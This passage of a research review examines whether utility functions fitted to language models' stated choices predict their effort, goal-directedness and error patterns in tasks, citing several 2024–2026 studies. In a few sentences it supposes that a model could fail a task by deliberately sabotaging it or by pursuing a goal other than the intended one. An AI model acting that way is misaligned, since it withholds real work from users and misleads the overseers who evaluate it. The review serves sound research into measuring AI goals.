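A utility function fitted to a model's stated choices may still fail to predict what the model does in a task. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a stated preference, and the answer has no consequences for the model.

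Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models' preferences affect their effort. They first fitted utilities to the stated choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models chose between outcomes, which were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

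The models then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would bring about an outcome if the model's entry won. The promised outcome was among the model's favourites for one entry and among those it ranked lowest for the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which entry was better.

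For each result, the last column below shows how much better than a coin flip someone's predictions would be if they knew the overall rate. MEG scores predictions in roughly this way.

| What the researchers compared | Result | Gain over chance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted utilities with held-out stated choices | 94.4% correct | 0.48 |
| Work for a preferred outcome with work for a dispreferred one | Preferred side won 51.2% | 0.0003 |
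| Work with an appeal for effort with work without one | Appeal won 76.8% | 0.15 |

The preferred outcome had no detectable effect on the models' work, even when the gap in utility was larger. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. The models had room to improve, since a direct appeal for effort did improve their work.

When the promised outcome was harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for which the prompt named no sponsor. The text about consequences could therefore affect quality, which is evidence against the models having treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. Training against harmful requests might explain this result without any general concern for outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that stated preferences don't motivate these models' writing, though Zhou and Ackerman couldn't afford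 to test the most capable models.

Models' stated preferences predict some of their other behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals resemble stated choices more closely than measures of task performance, such as translation quality, do.

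*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used games in which a model's moves affect its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It fitted preferences to the model's answers to direct questions and used them to predict its moves in the final round. The predicted and actual moves differed most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself. The differences for the partner and the environment depended on the game and the model. Poor planning can't explain these differences, because planning ahead no longer matters in the final round.

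### Effort towards a given goal

Instead of extracting a goal, an experimenter can give a model one and see how hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its abilities that a model uses:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of acting at random}}{\text{best result its abilities allow}-\text{result of acting at random}}.$$

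In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was inaccurate. Suppose a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and it actually builds one of 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over the random tower out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

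Everitt and colleagues estimated each skill by testing it separately. Most of the models they tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. The models typically measured each block fewer times as part of a larger task than when measuring was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than one prompt.

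This measure doesn't detect almost-agents. A thermostat does everything it can to keep the room at its setting, so it would get a perfect score. The quantilizer that draws from the top 10% would get 0.9, because it averages 0.95 where random choice gives 0.5 and the best action gives 1. Its deliberate restraint would look like a slight lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could also score below 1 because it was pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

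*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* varied the environment to distinguish a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness. Its agent performed well when changes left the task equally difficult, and when it had to reach a goal through intermediate steps. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which suggests that it did pursue the goal but was easily distracted.

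### Wrong goals or random failures?

A model that fails at a task may be consistently pursuing something else, or it may fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these possibilities by giving a model the same task many times. Its bias is how far its average answer lies from the correct one, and its variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, and error-incoherence is the variance's share:

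$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on scientific and general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

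Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as expected from statistics, but an agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The measure supports this only partly, because wrong goals are not the only cause of bias. Suppose a programming task has one test, which the model passes with probability $p$. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so error-incoherence is $p$. A model that cannot do the task fails every time and scores 0, as does a model that always sabotages it.

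Variance is also an ambiguous measure for almost-agents. The circular chooser makes the same choices every time, so it has no variance, even though no ranking of the options fits its choices. The naive gym-goer always buys the membership and always goes home, which would look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A system that picked a new goal for each attempt and pursued it flawlessly would have high variance and look incoherent.

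The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training objectives differed much from what the designers intended. They expect bias to come to dominate as models improve in cases where the objectives do differ. The study therefore gives little reassurance about the case that worries people most, in which developers have rewarded the wrong thing.

### Measuring agency inside the network

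Some researchers have tried to find goal-directedness in a network's internal activity. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, began with small artificial environments, where they generated policies in different ways. They chose some policies at random. For others, they chose a reward function at random and found a policy that was nearly optimal for it. A third method used sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, so good policies have to look far ahead.

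One measure of a policy's goal-directedness is how many times as likely the policy is under a reward-based method as under another method. A classifier can estimate this ratio. If the two methods are assumed equally likely at the start and the classifier gives an 80% probability that a policy came from the reward-based one, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Policies that kept more future states within reach and seldom stayed in one place tended to score higher.

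Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every word fragment and others feedback on one random fragment. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity, and it also worked on models trained on a different set of problems. But feedback on one random fragment doesn't require a model to look ahead, so the classifier may have learned to recognise a training method that has little to do with goals. Rajcic and Søgaard also question the link between sparse feedback and goals.

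Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's internal activity while it read the outcome's description. In larger models, these formulas accounted for the stated choices almost as well as the original fit did. These models therefore contain information about how they will rank outcomes, but the result doesn't show whether they use it for anything besides answering questions about which outcomes they prefer.

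Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose similar formulas for three aspects of agency: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. They hope regulators could use the formulas to limit agency, but report no experiments. An almost-agent might score high on persistence and low on rigidity, and a single score would not show this difference.

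### Which outcome each study supports

The studies seem to disagree partly because they observe different behaviour. Sorting them by the four outcomes of extraction makes this clearer.

| Study | What it observed | Outcome it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | The assistant's forced choices | Fit with error |
| *Randomness, Not Representation* | Comparisons of lives with a neutral answer | Misleading fit |
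| *Mind the Gap* | Choices with neutral answers | Undetermined |
| Ajavi and colleagues | Choices as one option improves | Fit with error, often large |
| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated choices by the same model | Undetermined between several rankings |
| Ford and colleagues | Numerical judgements about a person | Undetermined, since the questions disagree |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Quality of work | Misleading fit |
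| *Jointly Modeling Preferences* | Moves in games | Misleading fit for the model's own payoff |
| Everitt and colleagues | Effort towards a given goal | Fit with error |
| Hägele and colleagues | Repeated attempts at a task | Fit with error, mostly random on long tasks |

Xu and Rivera's classifier returns a score, not a utility function, so it belongs in none of these rows. None of the studies supports ruling out language models as agents altogether. A model that stacks blocks, measures them and corrects its plan is easier to predict from its goal than from a table of its responses. But that goal came from the prompt, and the utility function fitted to the same model's stated choices might have nothing to do with blocks.

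For a helper, the safest result would be a fitted utility function that specifies the kind of prompt it applies to and leaves outcomes unranked when the assistant declines to choose between them. Such a function would be useful for predicting the assistant's next answer to a similar question. Whether it also predicts the assistant's behavior as an agent must be tested separately in the task itself, and so far such functions have not predicted how much effort assistants put into writing.
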